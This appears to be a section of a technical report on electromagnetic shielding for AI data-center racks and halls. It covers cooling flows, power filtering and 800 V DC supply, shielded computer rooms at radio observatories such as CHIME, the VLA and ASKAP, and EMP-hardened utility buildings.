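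The rack needs more flow when the water arrives warmer. Lenovo's requirements for the GB300 rack are 59 liters a minute for water at 25°C, 89 at 35°C and 177 at 45°C. In each case the water would leave the rack at about 55°C. Warm water saves energy because outdoor dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, can often cool it without a chiller. But water at 45°C needs three times the flow of water at 25°C, and the pressure drop is eight times as high, at 18.4 psi (127 kPa) instead of 2.3 psi (16 kPa).

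Lenovo's rack connects to its cooling unit through a one-inch coupling. At 177 liters a minute, water in a one-inch bore would move at nearly 6 m/s, so the pipe at the shield wall should be wider. In a 50 mm pipe, the water would slow to about 1.5 m/s. If that pipe needs a honeycomb insert, one an inch deep with quarter-inch cells would reduce the pressure by one or two kilopascals, around 1% of the pressure drop across the rack.

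NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes coolant that enters a Rubin server at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. Removing 227 kW with that 10°C rise takes about 330 liters a minute. The coolant is a quarter propylene glycol and holds slightly less heat than pure water, so the true flow is a few percent higher. A 600 kW rack would need 870 liters a minute, and a 1 MW rack would need 1,450, which fits through a pipe with a bore of about 110 mm. The supply and return pipes for a 1 MW rack would take up a small part of a cabinet's back wall.

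### The heat that still goes into the air

The racks that shipped before Rubin release part of their heat into the room. According to HPE, liquid removes 115 kW of the GB200 rack's 132 kW and air removes the other 17 kW. For the GB300, Lenovo gives 118 kW for liquid and 18 kW for air. Cold plates cool the processors and switch chips, while fans blow air over the optical transceivers, drives and power distribution boards.

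That remainder is more than the load of an ordinary air-cooled rack. Removing it takes about 1 m³/s of air and 0.4 m² of honeycomb in each of the front and back doors, about a third of each door's area. A vented rack shield around a GB300 is therefore thermally possible.

Cooling the air inside the shield removes the need for vents. HPE sells a rear-door heat exchanger for the GB300 rack, which cools the exhaust before it reaches the room. In a sealed cabinet, the cooled air would need a way back to the front. A duct about 9 cm wide, running the full height of one side, would be enough at an air speed of 5 m/s. The exchanger needs much cooler water than the chips do, because Lenovo limits the air entering the servers to 35°C, and water at 45°C can't cool air to that temperature. The cabinet then has four coolant pipes through its wall, and the site needs a cold-water loop for about an eighth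 of the heat.

A shield around a Rubin rack does not need air vents. NVIDIA says that the servers have no fans, that their front panels are sealed and that liquid cools every chip and networking component. The shield can therefore be a plain metal enclosure with openings only for pipes, power and fiber. This makes a shielded 227 kW rack easier to cool than a shielded 60 kW rack would have been a few years ago.

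Some heat will still escape into the air inside the enclosure from warm pipes, the busbar and the power shelves, and the walls can remove only a little of it. A cabinet 0.7 m wide, 1.3 m deep and 2.4 m high has about 10.5 m² of side and top surface. With still air on both sides, that surface passes about 5 watts per square meter for each degree of temperature difference. If the inside is 20 K hotter than the room, the walls pass about 1 kW, less than half a percent of the rack's power. If the cold plates failed to capture 1% of the heat and it could leave only through the walls, the air inside would settle about 43 K above room temperature.

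In practice the coolant would take some of that heat back, and the air would probably settle a little above the coolant's temperature. Parts that normally sit in room air, such as power filters, door gaskets and optical connectors, would still be in air at 50°C or more. A small fan and radiator on a cooler water loop would solve this but would need another pair of pipes. Designers should measure the escaping heat on a real rack before leaving out the radiator.

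### Pods, halls and buildings

The table applies the two formulas to each placement, first assuming that air removes all the heat with a 15 K temperature rise, then that water does so with a 10 K rise. The honeycomb area is for the air intake, and the exhaust needs an equal area. The bore is for a single supply pipe with water moving at 2.5 m/s, and the return pipe is the same size.

| Shield around | Heat | Air flow | Honeycomb, each way | Water flow | Pipe bore, each way |
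|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GB300 rack | 130 kW | 7.2 m³/s | 2.9 m² | 190 L/min | 40 mm |
| One Vera Rubin rack | 227 kW | 12.5 m³/s | 5 m² | 330 L/min | 53 mm |
| One Kyber rack | 600 kW | 33 m³/s | 13 m² | 870 L/min | 86 mm |
| Pod of eight Vera Rubin racks | 1.8 MW | 100 m³/s | 40 m² | 2,600 L/min | 150 mm |
| Hall | 20 MW | 1,100 m³/s | 440 m² | 29,000 L/min | 500 mm |
| Building | 100 MW | 5,500 m³/s | 2,200 m² | 145,000 L/min | 1.1 m |

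A real hall would split its flow among several smaller pipes, for example four supply and four return pipes of 250 mm.

**Pod.** NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* rates a unit of eight GB200 racks with hybrid cooling at 1.2 MW. If air removes 17 or 18 kW from each rack, a shield around all eight needs about 3 m² of vent area for intake and the same for exhaust. That is roughly what a single rack would need if air removed all its heat, and a pod's long walls and roof have room for it. With Rubin racks, the pod needs only enough fresh air for the staff who go inside.

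A coolant distribution unit (CDU) is a heat exchanger with pumps that keeps the clean liquid in the racks' cold plates separate from the building water that goes to the outdoor coolers. HPE's unit removes 1.3 MW and serves at most eight GB300 racks. GIGABYTE lists a 1.8 MW unit with 5-inch connections on the building side. Eight Rubin racks at GIGABYTE's maximum of 240 kW each would produce 1.92 MW, so a pod of eight needs a second unit or a power cap.

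The CDU can stand inside or outside a pod shield. If it is outside, technicians can change its filters without entering the shielded space. Elliott mentions a manufacturer that calls for a change every 1,000 hours, or about every 42 days, because the channels in the cold plates are so narrow. Placing the CDU inside means that building water is the only coolant that crosses the shield. It is also better for protection against an electromagnetic pulse, but GIGABYTE's unit, with two 100 A supplies, would add eight filtered lines to the pod's wall.

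The shielded pod could also be larger than eight racks, because GIGABYTE's scalable unit has 12 management racks beside the eight for computing. Enclosing all 20 requires a much larger shield, but if the 12 stay outside, every link between them and the computing racks has to cross the shield.

**Room.** A shielded hall has space for the CDUs and, if needed, for air handlers, which blow the hall's air over coils of cold water so that the heat crosses the shield in water. In a 20 MW hall of GB300 racks, about 2.7 MW of heat would go into the air. Removing it by sending that air outside would take about 59 m² of honeycomb for intake and the same for exhaust. With air handlers, the hall needs only enough ventilation for people, which for 20 people at 10 liters a second each takes less than 0.1 m² of vent. The chillers and dry coolers can stand outside the shield.

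Twenty megawatts would power 88 Rubin racks, or 11 pods, if all of it went to GPU racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 MW for every 16 GPU racks, including storage, networking and other support, so a site with 20 MW in total would hold about 64 GPU racks.

**Building.** At 100 MW, the dry coolers have to stand outside the shield, because coolers inside would need about 4,400 m² of honeycomb for intake and exhaust together, and a building 62 m square has only 3,844 m² of roof. The water pipes then cross the shield with a total opening of about 1 m² each way, but the coolers need their own protection against a pulse. Whether the site also needs chillers depends on the climate. NVIDIA gives the examples of Ireland, where a site may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, and Arizona, where it may need it for much of the year.

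The US military standard for pulse protection requires generators to be inside the shield, where they add heat. Diesel engines turn roughly 40% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so generating 100 MW of electricity also produces about 150 MW of heat, more than the computers do. The generators may run for only a few hours a year, but the shield needs permanent openings for their air, exhaust and coolant.

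For chassis shields the calculation barely changes. A fully liquid-cooled server tray needs no vent, and its share of the flow is small.

### When the coolant stops

Elliott points out that each rack of this kind has one pipe in and one out, so redundancy at the rack is impossible. If the flow stops, the chips have to slow down or switch off within seconds, whether or not there is a shield. NVIDIA says the Rubin rack weighs roughly 4,000 pounds (1,800 kg). If its heat spread evenly through that much metal, the rack would warm by about 15 K a minute at full power, but the heat starts in the chips, so they warm much faster. If a GPU, its cold plate and the coolant in the plate together absorb 1 kilojoule per degree, and the GPU gives off 2 kW, its temperature rises 2 K every second.

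A second problem in a hybrid rack is that a sealed cabinet holds little air, perhaps 1.5 m³, which 18 kW would heat by about 10 K a second if nothing else absorbed the heat. An open hall has thousands of cubic meters of air, and a shielded room falls between the two. Fifty hybrid racks in a room 10 × 20 m with a 4 m ceiling would heat its air by nearly 1 K a second until the walls and equipment absorbed some of the heat.

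The automatic shutdown therefore has to respond to sensors inside the shield, preferably coolant flow sensors. Staff monitoring the hall temperature would see almost no change, because the heat stays in the cabinet. The cabinet also hides leaks. Lenovo lists leak detectors for the rack as separate modules, and in a shielded rack their alarms have to reach the outside over fiber or a filtered wire.

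To keep computing through a short interruption, an owner needs stored cold water and battery-powered pumps. Cooling a 20 MW hall for five minutes takes about 145 m³ of water if the water warms by 10 K. A tank of that size fits inside a large shielded hall or a shielded building, but a shielded rack or pod would have to draw on a tank outside the shield.

### Current and filters

Currie (2023), in *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, describes a range of power filters from the British maker MPE that runs from 16 A, for a single power inlet, to 4,800 A, for the main supply of a building. The rating needed depends on the current, which for a balanced three-phase supply at voltage V is

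I = P / (√3 V).

At 415 V, HPE's 132 kW rack draws 184 A in each phase, and a load of 192 kW, which HPE advises planning for, would draw 267 A. The rack has eight power shelves, which convert alternating current to direct current at 50 V. Each shelf has its own feed with three phase wires and a neutral, so the rack needs 32 filtered lines. An owner could instead bring one large feed through the cabinet wall on four lines and divide it inside, but the cabinet would then need room for the circuit breakers.

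For 88 Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW each, about 20 MW in total, the number of filtered lines depends heavily on where the shield is placed. The table assumes no spare feeds.

| Filters at | Lines with 415 V AC supply | Current per line | Lines with 800 V DC supply | Current per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tray | 4,752 (at 54 V DC) | About 200 A | 4,752 if trays keep 54 V | About 200 A |
| Every rack, one feed per power shelf | 1,408 | 79 A | Not applicable | Not applicable |
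| Every rack, one combined feed | 352 | 316 A | 176 | 284 A |
| Every pod | 44 | 2,530 A | 22 | 2,270 A |
| The hall | 24 | 4,640 A | 12 | 4,170 A |

The tray row assumes that the rack's 18 compute trays draw about 90% of its power. The hall row uses six feeds, which leaves a margin of only about 3% on the largest filters in Currie's range. Eight feeds would be more sensible and would bring the total to 32 lines. Operators usually also want a second, independent supply, which doubles every figure.

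A 100 MW building would need at least 116 lines of 4,800 A at 415 V. Bringing the power in at 13.8 kV would cut the current to about 4,200 A in each of three conductors. The transformers would then have to be inside the shield, adding their heat there, and the filters would need insulation for 13.8 kV.

At the NSA's 2% limit on voltage drop, a 227 kW rack could lose up to 4.5 kW in its filters and a 20 MW hall up to 400 kW. Good filters should lose much less, but the loss is worth calculating for each one because heat grows with the square of the current. One milliohm of resistance gives off 100 W at 316 A and over 21 kW at 4,640 A, so a filter for a hall needs a resistance of a few hundredths of a milliohm.

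If a filter box inside a sealed rack lost even 1% of the rack's power, it would release more than twice the heat that the rack's walls can pass. The box should therefore go on the outside of the wall or have its own cold plate.

Currie adds that filters take up space and cause leakage currents. The leakage flows through capacitors between each wire and ground. On a 240 V, 50 Hz line, a 50-microfarad capacitor passes about 3.8 A whether or not the computers are busy. These currents largely cancel in a well-balanced three-phase supply, but protective devices that trip when current flows to ground still have to allow for them.

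Capacitors in the rack can reduce the peak current that the filters must carry. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack stores 400 joules per GPU, enough in total to supply the whole rack for about an eighth of a second. NVIDIA says this cuts peak current by up to 25%.

### The change to 800 volts

Supplying a high-power rack at low voltage takes a very large current. At 54 V, a 227 kW rack carries about 4,200 A on its busbar, and a 1 MW rack would carry 18,500 A. NVIDIA calculates that the 1 MW rack would need up to 200 kg of copper busbar, and that its power shelves would fill up to 64 units of rack height, leaving no room for computers. The company plans to supply future racks with direct current at 800 V, on two conductors.

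The main benefit of 800 V DC for a shield is that fewer power lines pass through it. A 227 kW rack would need two filters of about 284 A instead of four of about 316 A. A 600 kW rack would need two of 750 A and a 1 MW rack two of 1,250 A, both well within the range of sizes that Currie lists. NVIDIA also expects 800 V DC to carry 85% more power than 415 V AC through the same size of conductor. Steady leakage through the filters' capacitors almost disappears, because a capacitor blocks direct current.

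Conversion from alternating current would move out of the rack, along with its heat. The power shelves in Lenovo's GB300 rack have a stated minimum efficiency of 97.5%, so at full load they can release about 3.5 kW inside the enclosure, a fifth of the heat that the rack sends into the air.

Direct current also complicates filtering and protection. It constantly magnetizes the core of a filter's coil in one direction, which can saturate the core, though winding both conductors around the same core cancels most of the effect. The capacitors need a higher voltage rating. Arcs are harder to put out because the current never passes through zero, and NVIDIA lists overcurrent protection among the matters that still need work.

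According to TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026), which draws on the research firm TrendForce, the 800 V power rack is optional for Vera Rubin, with wider use expected from the Rubin Ultra generation. Full-scale production of 800 V data centers was to coincide with Kyber in 2027, so a delay to Kyber could delay it too. Most shielded halls ordered now will probably start with alternating current and will need wall space for a second set of filters later.

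The converters can go in several places. NVIDIA plans to convert 13.8 kV alternating current to 800 V at the edge of the data center. ServerNews' *Visionbay.ai разработала типовой проект ИИ-фабрики с питанием 800 В DC* describes a design from a unit of Foxconn that puts the conversion in a power center for each cluster of racks. If the converters are outside a room or pod shield, their heat stays outside too, and electricians can service them without entering the protected space. But protection against a nuclear pulse would have to cover the converters as well.

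## Shielded computer rooms in service at radio observatories

Radio telescopes receive such faint signals that radio noise from the computers processing them can easily drown them out. Observatories therefore build shielded rooms for these computers. They have no secrets to protect, and they publish the designs, the test results and many of the faults. Their papers and memos are the best open evidence on how a room shield performs with working computers inside.

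*VLA Site-Generated RFI Control Plan* (Mertely and Perley, 2006) sets emission limits for devices near the Very Large Array (VLA), a radio telescope of 27 dishes in New Mexico. A device 200 m from the nearest dish may radiate about 3 trillionths of a watt in a 15 kHz channel at 1.5 GHz. A Dell desktop PC that the observatory tested emitted about a billionth of a watt, some 300 times the limit, so it needed roughly 25 dB of shielding at that distance. Ten thousand such PCs radiating in the same channel would need about 65 dB.

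### CHIME's GPU rooms

The Canadian Hydrogen Intensity Mapping Experiment (CHIME) is a telescope in British Columbia that observes from 400 to 800 MHz. Its correlator, the computer that combines the signals from all 2,048 receiver inputs, has 256 server nodes with four GPU chips each. Denman and colleagues report that the nodes sit in two 40-foot shipping containers, each holding a commercial Faraday cage (a closed metal room) that provides at least about 110 dB of shielding from below 1 MHz to many gigahertz.

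Each cage has 128 nodes in 13 open racks, plus two racks of networking and monitoring equipment. Almost everything that crosses the shield passes through the two end walls. One wall has the power filters and a brass panel half a meter square for the data lines, and the other has the door, a honeycomb vent and a second brass panel for the coolant pipes. Five three-phase cables supply power at 208 V, each carrying roughly 50 A in normal use.

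The fibers pass through the inch-wide, foot-long ducts mentioned earlier, which Denman and colleagues say attenuate frequencies below about 6 GHz by 190 to 380 dB. The cutoff formulas give similar figures. An empty duct of that width cuts off near 6.9 GHz, and a length of twelve diameters gives 384 dB of attenuation far below that frequency and 192 dB at 6 GHz. The ducts therefore attenuate at least 80 dB more than the cage around them.

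But the fibers' glass and plastic lower the cutoff. If they filled a duct densely enough to double its average permittivity, the cutoff would fall to about 4.9 GHz. That would not affect a telescope that observes below 800 MHz, but the owner of an AI computer who has to meet a limit at 10 GHz should choose narrower ducts. Packed that densely, even a half-inch duct would cut off just under 10 GHz, while a quarter-inch duct would cut off near 20 GHz.

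Each node draws about 700 W, under the 1,000 W the designers allowed for, because the team runs the GPUs below their normal clock speed. The nodes together draw 180 kW and the whole installation about 220 kW, including 33 kW for the coolant pump and the outdoor fans.

Cold plates cool the GPUs and CPUs, and a radiator on the front of each node cools the air circulating inside the cage. A unit at the top of each rack transfers the rack's heat to a second loop of liquid, which leaves through the brass panel and releases the heat to the outdoor air in a dry cooler, without a chiller. The designers decided against refrigerated air because it takes a lot of electricity and would have meant moving large volumes of air through the shield.

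The weak point was the rack-top heat exchanger. The manufacturer's simulations predicted a temperature gap of 0.2°C per kilowatt, but the team measured about 1.24°C. For a 7 kW rack, the gap is nearly 9°C instead of 1.4°C. The air in the cage therefore runs about 14°C warmer than the air outdoors. The GPUs tolerate this easily, but some server and switch parts are cooled only by that air. Denman and colleagues expected to have to shut the system down around midday in the hottest weeks of the year. Staff in an ordinary computer room could bring in extra cold air for those weeks, but this is much harder in a sealed metal room.

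Sensors in the cages detect coolant leaks, overheating and open doors. A severe fault automatically stops the software or cuts power to the affected racks.

The 110 dB figure is for the cage itself, and Denman and colleagues report no test after installers added the filters, pipes and fibers. The telescope's results are an indirect check, because CHIME has discovered thousands of fast radio bursts (brief flashes from distant galaxies) and could hardly have done so if the computer room beside it leaked much radio noise. This check covers only the frequencies CHIME observes.

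### CHIME's successor

CHIME's team and its partners are now building a larger telescope, CHORD, on the same site. Bandura, Belostotski and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Canadian Hydrogen Observatory and Radio Transient Detector (CHORD) Project*, say that its shielded rooms build directly on experience with CHIME. The GPU correlator goes into a double-wide 40-foot container with a built-in shielded room. The correlator has 64 Dell servers with 128 NVIDIA A40 GPUs, and its chips alone are rated at about 58 kW.

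Two smaller rooms among the dishes house the electronics that digitize the antenna signals. Bandura and colleagues specify more than 100 dB of shielding for these rooms. Each takes in 512 coaxial cables, which also carry power out to the antennas. According to *Architecture and Validation of the CRS F-Engine for the CHORD Radio Telescope* (2026), an industrial chiller outside each room circulates liquid to radiators mounted directly under the electronics, and the equipment's own fans pull the room's air through the radiators.

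The main change from CHIME's GPU rooms is the chilled water. Unlike a dry cooler, a chiller can deliver coolant colder than the outdoor air, so CHORD should be able to run through hot afternoons, though it will use more electricity. The design is still largely untested because the first observations used only three dishes and did not need the GPUs. The full telescope is due to enter commissioning in 2028.

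### What happened to the VLA's rooms

The VLA has the longest public record of shielding measurements. Its original correlator room was designed to provide more than 90 dB of shielding up to 1 GHz, and staff believed that it still provided nearly that much. Patscheck (2002) tested the room in *Shielding Characteristics Of the Correlator Room, SLOB, Pedestal and Vertex Rooms* and found that it did not. From those tests, Mertely and Perley later rated the room at 50 dB and attributed the loss to age, use and openings made in the shield. Patscheck also noted that one of the two doors was often open while the telescope was observing, especially when staff were going in or out.

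The west shielded room in the VLA control building regained some of its lost shielding after fairly ordinary maintenance. Until 2017 neither door sealed fully, even with the handles fully turned. Staff then cleaned and readjusted both. They had also recently removed unfiltered network cables, filtered the fire-alarm wiring and installed a waveguide port for optical fiber. *VLA Control Building West Shielded Room Shielding Test Report* (Mertely and Fennell, 2018) reports typically 20 dB more attenuation than in 2002.

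The measured shielding ranged from 50 dB at 250 MHz, at the cable-entry panels, to about 75 dB around 1.5 GHz, at the door. The tests covered three places on one wall at nine frequencies, with only the inner door shut. They stopped at 6 GHz because most of the PCs, laptops and switches the observatory had tested emitted broadband noise only up to about 3 GHz. An AI owner with faster chips and an adversary to worry about would have to test at higher frequencies.

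The VLA's replacement correlator got a new room. *WIDAR Under Construction*, from the National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO), which built the VLA, describes it as an enormous copper-shielded space with a raised floor inside the control building. The specification called for more than 100 dB of shielding up to 10 GHz, but Mertely and Perley report that tests in April 2006 showed less than 80 dB because of openings added after the shield went up. Crews then improved the connector panel, and the two engineers assumed, rather than measured, 90 dB for planning.

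In both rooms the sheet metal was adequate, and the losses came from doors and cable entries, as the calculations predict. But the VLA's old room had lost around 40 dB of shielding, far more than the 15 dB the Army measured on worn doors.

The VLA's engineers also learned not to rely on a shielding measurement at a single frequency. The shielded racks that NRAO measured performed best near 1 GHz, so a room tested only at that frequency would probably appear to shield better than it does at other frequencies.

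### Two layers of shielding in Australia

ASKAP, the Australian Square Kilometre Array Pathfinder, is a telescope of 36 dishes in a protected radio-quiet zone in Western Australia. Its control building has one shield inside another. *The Australian Square Kilometre Array Pathfinder* (2014) reports more than 80 dB of shielding for the outer shield, which encloses offices, workshops, air conditioning, water treatment and electrical switchgear. A second 80 dB shield surrounds the computers.

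The later *Australian Square Kilometre Array Pathfinder* (2021) says that the building attenuates radio emissions by 160 dB. That is the sum of the two layers' attenuations, which nested shields do not always reach. It would also be very hard to measure. By a rough calculation, even a perfect receiver could measure at most about 140 dB with the transmitter and receiver settings used in the VLA's 2018 test. The 160 dB is therefore best read as a design figure.

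Chilled water carries the heat out, and a hybrid system can release it into the ground or the air, whichever is more efficient at the time. According to *Practical solutions for realising an RFI compliant building* (Abeywickrema, Allen and colleagues, 2013), the water reaches the processors through pipes with radio-frequency filtering.

The telescope still picks up some interference from the observatory's own equipment. *Survey and Monitoring of ASKAP's RFI Environment and Trends I* (2023) reports contaminated data at regularly spaced frequencies where the site's separate radio monitors detected nothing, which points to a source within the observatory. The interference does not necessarily come from the building, since one early cause was a calibration source mounted on the dishes. Even 160 dB of shielding around the main computers cannot make a site quiet if other electronics outside the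 shield emit interference. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a badly shielded storage system next to a well-shielded GPU hall.

The same site is getting a much larger shielded facility for SKA-Low, the low-frequency half of the international Square Kilometre Array. *SKA-Low construction update* (Schinckel, 2025) describes 21 factory-built modules, each more than twice the size of a shipping container, that will hold 180 racks in total. About 65,000 optical fibers will bring in signals from the antennas near the center of the telescope. Another 18 small shielded facilities serve the more distant antennas.

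*How the SKA is turning a $3 billion build into a window*, by the project's cost consultants, RLB, describes the main enclosure as fully welded steel with two Faraday cages and airlock-style entrances, where the inner door opens only after the outer one closes. Interlocked doors would have prevented the habit Patscheck saw at the VLA. Building the modules in a factory moves much of the welding away from a remote desert, but the joints between modules must still be made on site. RLB and Schinckel give neither a decibel figure nor a heat load. Test runs may start in 2027, according to Amateur Radio Newsline's *WORLD'S LARGEST RADIO TELESCOPE GAINS RFI PROTECTION* (2025).

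### Shielding part of a building, or all of it

South Africa's MeerKAT telescope keeps its computers in the Karoo Array Processor Building, which opened in March 2014, according to Creamer Media (2014). *Hydrogen Epoch of Reionization Array (HERA)* (2016) says the building also houses the correlator of an earlier seven-dish telescope, and SKAO's *Central Processing Facilities* (2022) says the SKA's dishes in South Africa will use it too.

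*EMC Aspects of the Square Kilometre Array in South Africa* (Reader, 2014) describes a partly underground building with the excavated soil banked beside it as part of the shield. Builders connected the steel reinforcement in the concrete to an earth mat and a ring conductor, and checked every cable entry. Power lines near the telescope run underground. The paper gives no attenuation figure for the finished building. Large buildings are awkward to test from the ground, so Pienaar, Otto and colleagues (2016), in *Building electromagnetic shielding characterisation using multicopter*, proposed flying a calibrated receiver around this one on a drone.

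*RADIO FREQUENCY SHIELDING OF A MULTI-STORIED BUILDING AT GMRT OBSERVATORY* (Raybole, Sureshkumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a cheaper example at the Giant Metrewave Radio Telescope in India, where stainless steel mesh encloses an entire two-story building. The building is about 31 m square and contains a 200-seat auditorium. Four laboratories upstairs have a second shield of finer copper mesh, insulated from the outer one, and each has its own power filter so that noise can't travel between laboratories along the wiring.

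The team measured more than 49 dB of shielding up to 2 GHz. The whole building cost about $0.8 million, or roughly $540 per square meter of floor. Spot-welded mesh can evidently shield a building usefully at that price, but this building holds people and test benches, so it has never had to release as much heat as a data hall does.

### Shielded racks inside shielded rooms

LEDA, a low-frequency experiment in California, put its GPU correlator in a single shielded rack inside a screened machine room. The SL5 draft proposes the same arrangement for machines that hold model weights. *Digital Signal Processing using Stream High Performance Computing* (2014) specifies more than 40 dB of shielding up to 20 GHz for the rack. Tests at 40 MHz suggested about 50 dB, and the room adds about 60 dB. The paper doesn't give a combined figure.

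The rack draws 9 kW and cools itself with about 3,200 cubic feet of air a minute (1.5 m³/s). The air enters and leaves through honeycomb panels in the front and back doors, with cells an eighth of an inch wide. The flow is this high because the designers wanted temperature swings of less than 5°C in the rack. With a 15°C rise, the same flow would carry away about 27 kW. So a rack already in service moves enough air through honeycomb to cool two or three times its own load, though still far less than a GB300 rack would need.

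Shielded cabinets in the field have simpler problems, such as poor access. *The Murchison Widefield Array Phase III upgrade* (2026) explains that the telescope's first cabinets sat low to the ground and held equipment in an awkward position, which made the work tiring for technicians and bad connections more likely. The new cabinet has two upright racks side by side, with large doors on both long sides. Its emissions must stay at least 20 dB below the US military's MIL-STD-461F limit from 30 MHz to 3 GHz.

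Heat constrains even small shielded enclosures. The SKA's South African dishes have a shielded cabinet with no air conditioning, the project's network architect told Data Center Dynamics. At the Westerbork telescope in the Netherlands, each dish has a Faraday cage in a 20-foot container, and *Apertif, Phased Array Feeds for the Westerbork Synthesis Radio Telescope* (2021) gives 6.5 kW as the limit of the cage's air conditioning.

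### How government rooms compare

Few measurements of government computer rooms in service are public, so the comparison is mostly with requirements. The table gives the observatory test results.

| Enclosure | Designed for | Measured | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA original correlator room | Over 90 dB up to 1 GHz | About 50 dB | 2002 |
| Same room after repairs | Over 90 dB up to 1 GHz | 50 to 75 dB, 50 MHz to 6 GHz | 2018 |
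| VLA new correlator room | Over 100 dB up to 10 GHz | Under 80 dB | 2006 |
| LEDA rack | Over 40 dB up to 20 GHz | About 50 dB at 40 MHz | 2014 |
| Indian two-story building | Not given | Over 49 dB up to 2 GHz | 2022 |
| Field equipment shelter | Not given | At least 30 dB, about 40 dB on average, 0.2 to 3 GHz | 2006 |

The last row is from *LWDA Shelter Shielding Factor* (Pihlström, Mertely and Aguilera, 2006). None of these enclosures reaches the 100 dB that the NSA specifies for shielded rooms, although only the VLA's new room was meant to. At the frequencies tested, several would meet the NSA's old 50 dB specification for foil-lined rooms or come very close.

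Ordinary government construction provides shielding in the same range. USA-CERL, the US Army's construction research laboratory, tested wall panels made of foil-backed gypsum board with metal mesh or lead foil added. The panels met a 60 dB requirement, but a seam reduced the shielding by as much as 10 dB.

Secure government rooms may hold up better than the VLA's did, because accreditors can insist on repairs and the NSA requires a five-year guarantee. If an AI company buys a 100 dB room and never tests it again, the room will probably hold up more like the VLA's.

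### What carries over to an AI hall

Observatory rooms differ most from AI halls in heat load. CHIME's cages each hold about 92 kW of equipment on roughly 30 m² of floor, or 3 kW/m². Fifty Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW each in a 10 × 20 m room would come to about 57 kW/m², nearly 20 times as much. Each rack would draw more than 30 times as much power as one of CHIME's.

Even so, CHIME's method should scale better than those ratios suggest, because liquid carries the heat out. A panel the size of CHIME's, half a meter square, has room for four pipes with a 150 mm bore, which could remove about 3.6 MW at the flow speeds used earlier. Pipes that wide would need honeycomb inserts to block gigahertz signals. The room of 50 Rubin racks would need four such panels. CHIME had trouble with its heat exchangers, and a shielded room has little cold air in reserve, so its owner should test the cooling under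 full load before the machines become essential.

Observatories show that many fibers can cross a shield. SKA-Low's 65,000 fibers average about 360 per rack, compared with about ten multi-fiber input cables per rack at CHIME. If each of the 72 GPUs in an AI rack had one 800-gigabit link on 16 fibers, the rack would need about 1,150 fibers. But nearly all of a telescope's fibers have to cross the shield because its data comes from outside, whereas most of an AI cluster's traffic would stay inside a room shield.

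People passing through the shield are a greater problem for AI halls than for observatories. Much of the equipment at a remote telescope needs few visits, and at CHIME operators can switch individual outlets off and on over the network. A large AI hall has technicians inside all day. ASKAP's layout would suit such a hall because the offices and workshops are inside the outer shield, so staff cross only the inner one as they work. Interlocked doors like those at SKA-Low matter more as more people pass through.

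How good the shield has to be also depends on its purpose. An observatory protects a known receiver at a known distance, and only at the frequencies where it observes. If a little interference gets through, software can discard the affected data, and managers can switch off a noisy device during an observation. A shield against eavesdropping has to be better, because an eavesdropper can come closer than the nearest dish, choose the frequency where the shield is weakest, and wait for someone to open a door.

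In other respects, astronomers are harder to shield against than eavesdroppers. Every emission bothers them, including noise from lights and power supplies that reveals nothing about the data. They also have huge antennas and can average a signal for hours, while an eavesdropper following the details of a computation has less freedom to average unless the machine repeats the same operation many times. So a room whose emissions a sensitive telescope can't detect from 200 m away would probably defeat most eavesdroppers at that distance and in that band.

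AI companies could decide how much shielding to buy the way observatories do, by measuring their equipment's emissions, instead of assuming that every room needs 100 dB. At the VLA, engineers test equipment with its covers open, measure the shielding separately, and calculate whether the emissions that get through would exceed the limit at the nearest dish. SKA-Low has a test chamber for the same job, built under a €1 million contract, according to SKAO's *University spin out delivers unique facility in Western Australia*. *The SKA Particle Array Prototype* (2020) reports that equipment on the ASKAP site between 1 and 10 km from the other telescopes needed 20 dB of extra shielding, while the control building's walls counted toward the shielding required for a computer inside it.

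A telescope also detects leaks from its own computers whenever it observes, as ASKAP's survey shows. An AI site has no telescope, but it could continuously run sensitive receivers outside the shield. They would detect a failed door seal within minutes, whereas the VLA's doors leaked for years between tests.

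## Whole buildings hardened against electromagnetic pulse

Electric utilities have built some of the largest civilian shields on public record, mainly to keep out electromagnetic pulses. A grid operator wants its control room to survive a nuclear pulse so that staff can restart the power system afterward. This requires the generators to survive as well as the computers.

### What an ordinary building already blocks

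The first part of a nuclear pulse lasts about a microsecond, and international standards assume that it peaks at 50,000 volts per meter outdoors. The US National Coordinating Center for Communications' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) gives 10 to 20 dB as an example of the protection a building provides without special measures. Even at 20 dB, a field of 5,000 volts per meter would reach the equipment.

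The protection depends on how much connected metal the walls contain. Dry wood has almost no effect, and plain concrete absorbs a little, mainly because of the moisture in it. Reinforcing bars help more if builders join them electrically where they cross, because the bars then act as a coarse mesh. A mesh with bars 20 cm apart provides about 38 dB of shielding at 10 MHz, 18 dB at 100 MHz and none at 750 MHz or above, according to the slot formula given earlier. Windows and doors reduce these figures. A reinforced building may therefore weaken much of a nuclear pulse while barely affecting the gigahertz signals that computers emit.

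Metal buildings shield better. EPRI (2014), the research institute of the US electric power industry, summarizes tests by a utility that had developed a factory-built metal control building for its substations. The design averaged 40 to 50 dB of shielding over a wide range of frequencies with no control cables connected and few openings in the walls. One in service at a 345 kV substation, with all its cables connected, averaged 30 to 40 dB. A metal building about 30 years old, with dozens of conduit openings from years of maintenance, averaged 20 to 40 dB. The utility proposed removing wall openings and antennas, adding conductive door gaskets, and putting metal screens over the ventilation fans.

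### What US guidance recommends

The National Coordinating Center for Communications defines four levels of protection according to how long an outage the owner can accept. Levels 1 and 2 rely mostly on surge protectors, backup power and fiber-optic cable. Level 3, for organizations that can accept only minutes of outage, calls for shielded racks, rooms or buildings with at least 30 dB of attenuation up to 10 GHz. Level 4, for those that can accept only seconds, calls for at least 80 dB up to 10 GHz, with double-door entrances and regular testing.

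The center's figures help explain why 30 dB can be enough. In an unshielded building, a pulse could induce about 20,000 volts on internal cables in the worst case. A 30 dB shield would cut that to about 630 volts, and an 80 dB shield would cut it to 2 volts. Ordinary commercial equipment has to keep working in tests with similarly fast pulses of 500 volts on data lines and 1,000 volts on power lines, and it can probably take at least twice those voltages before being damaged.

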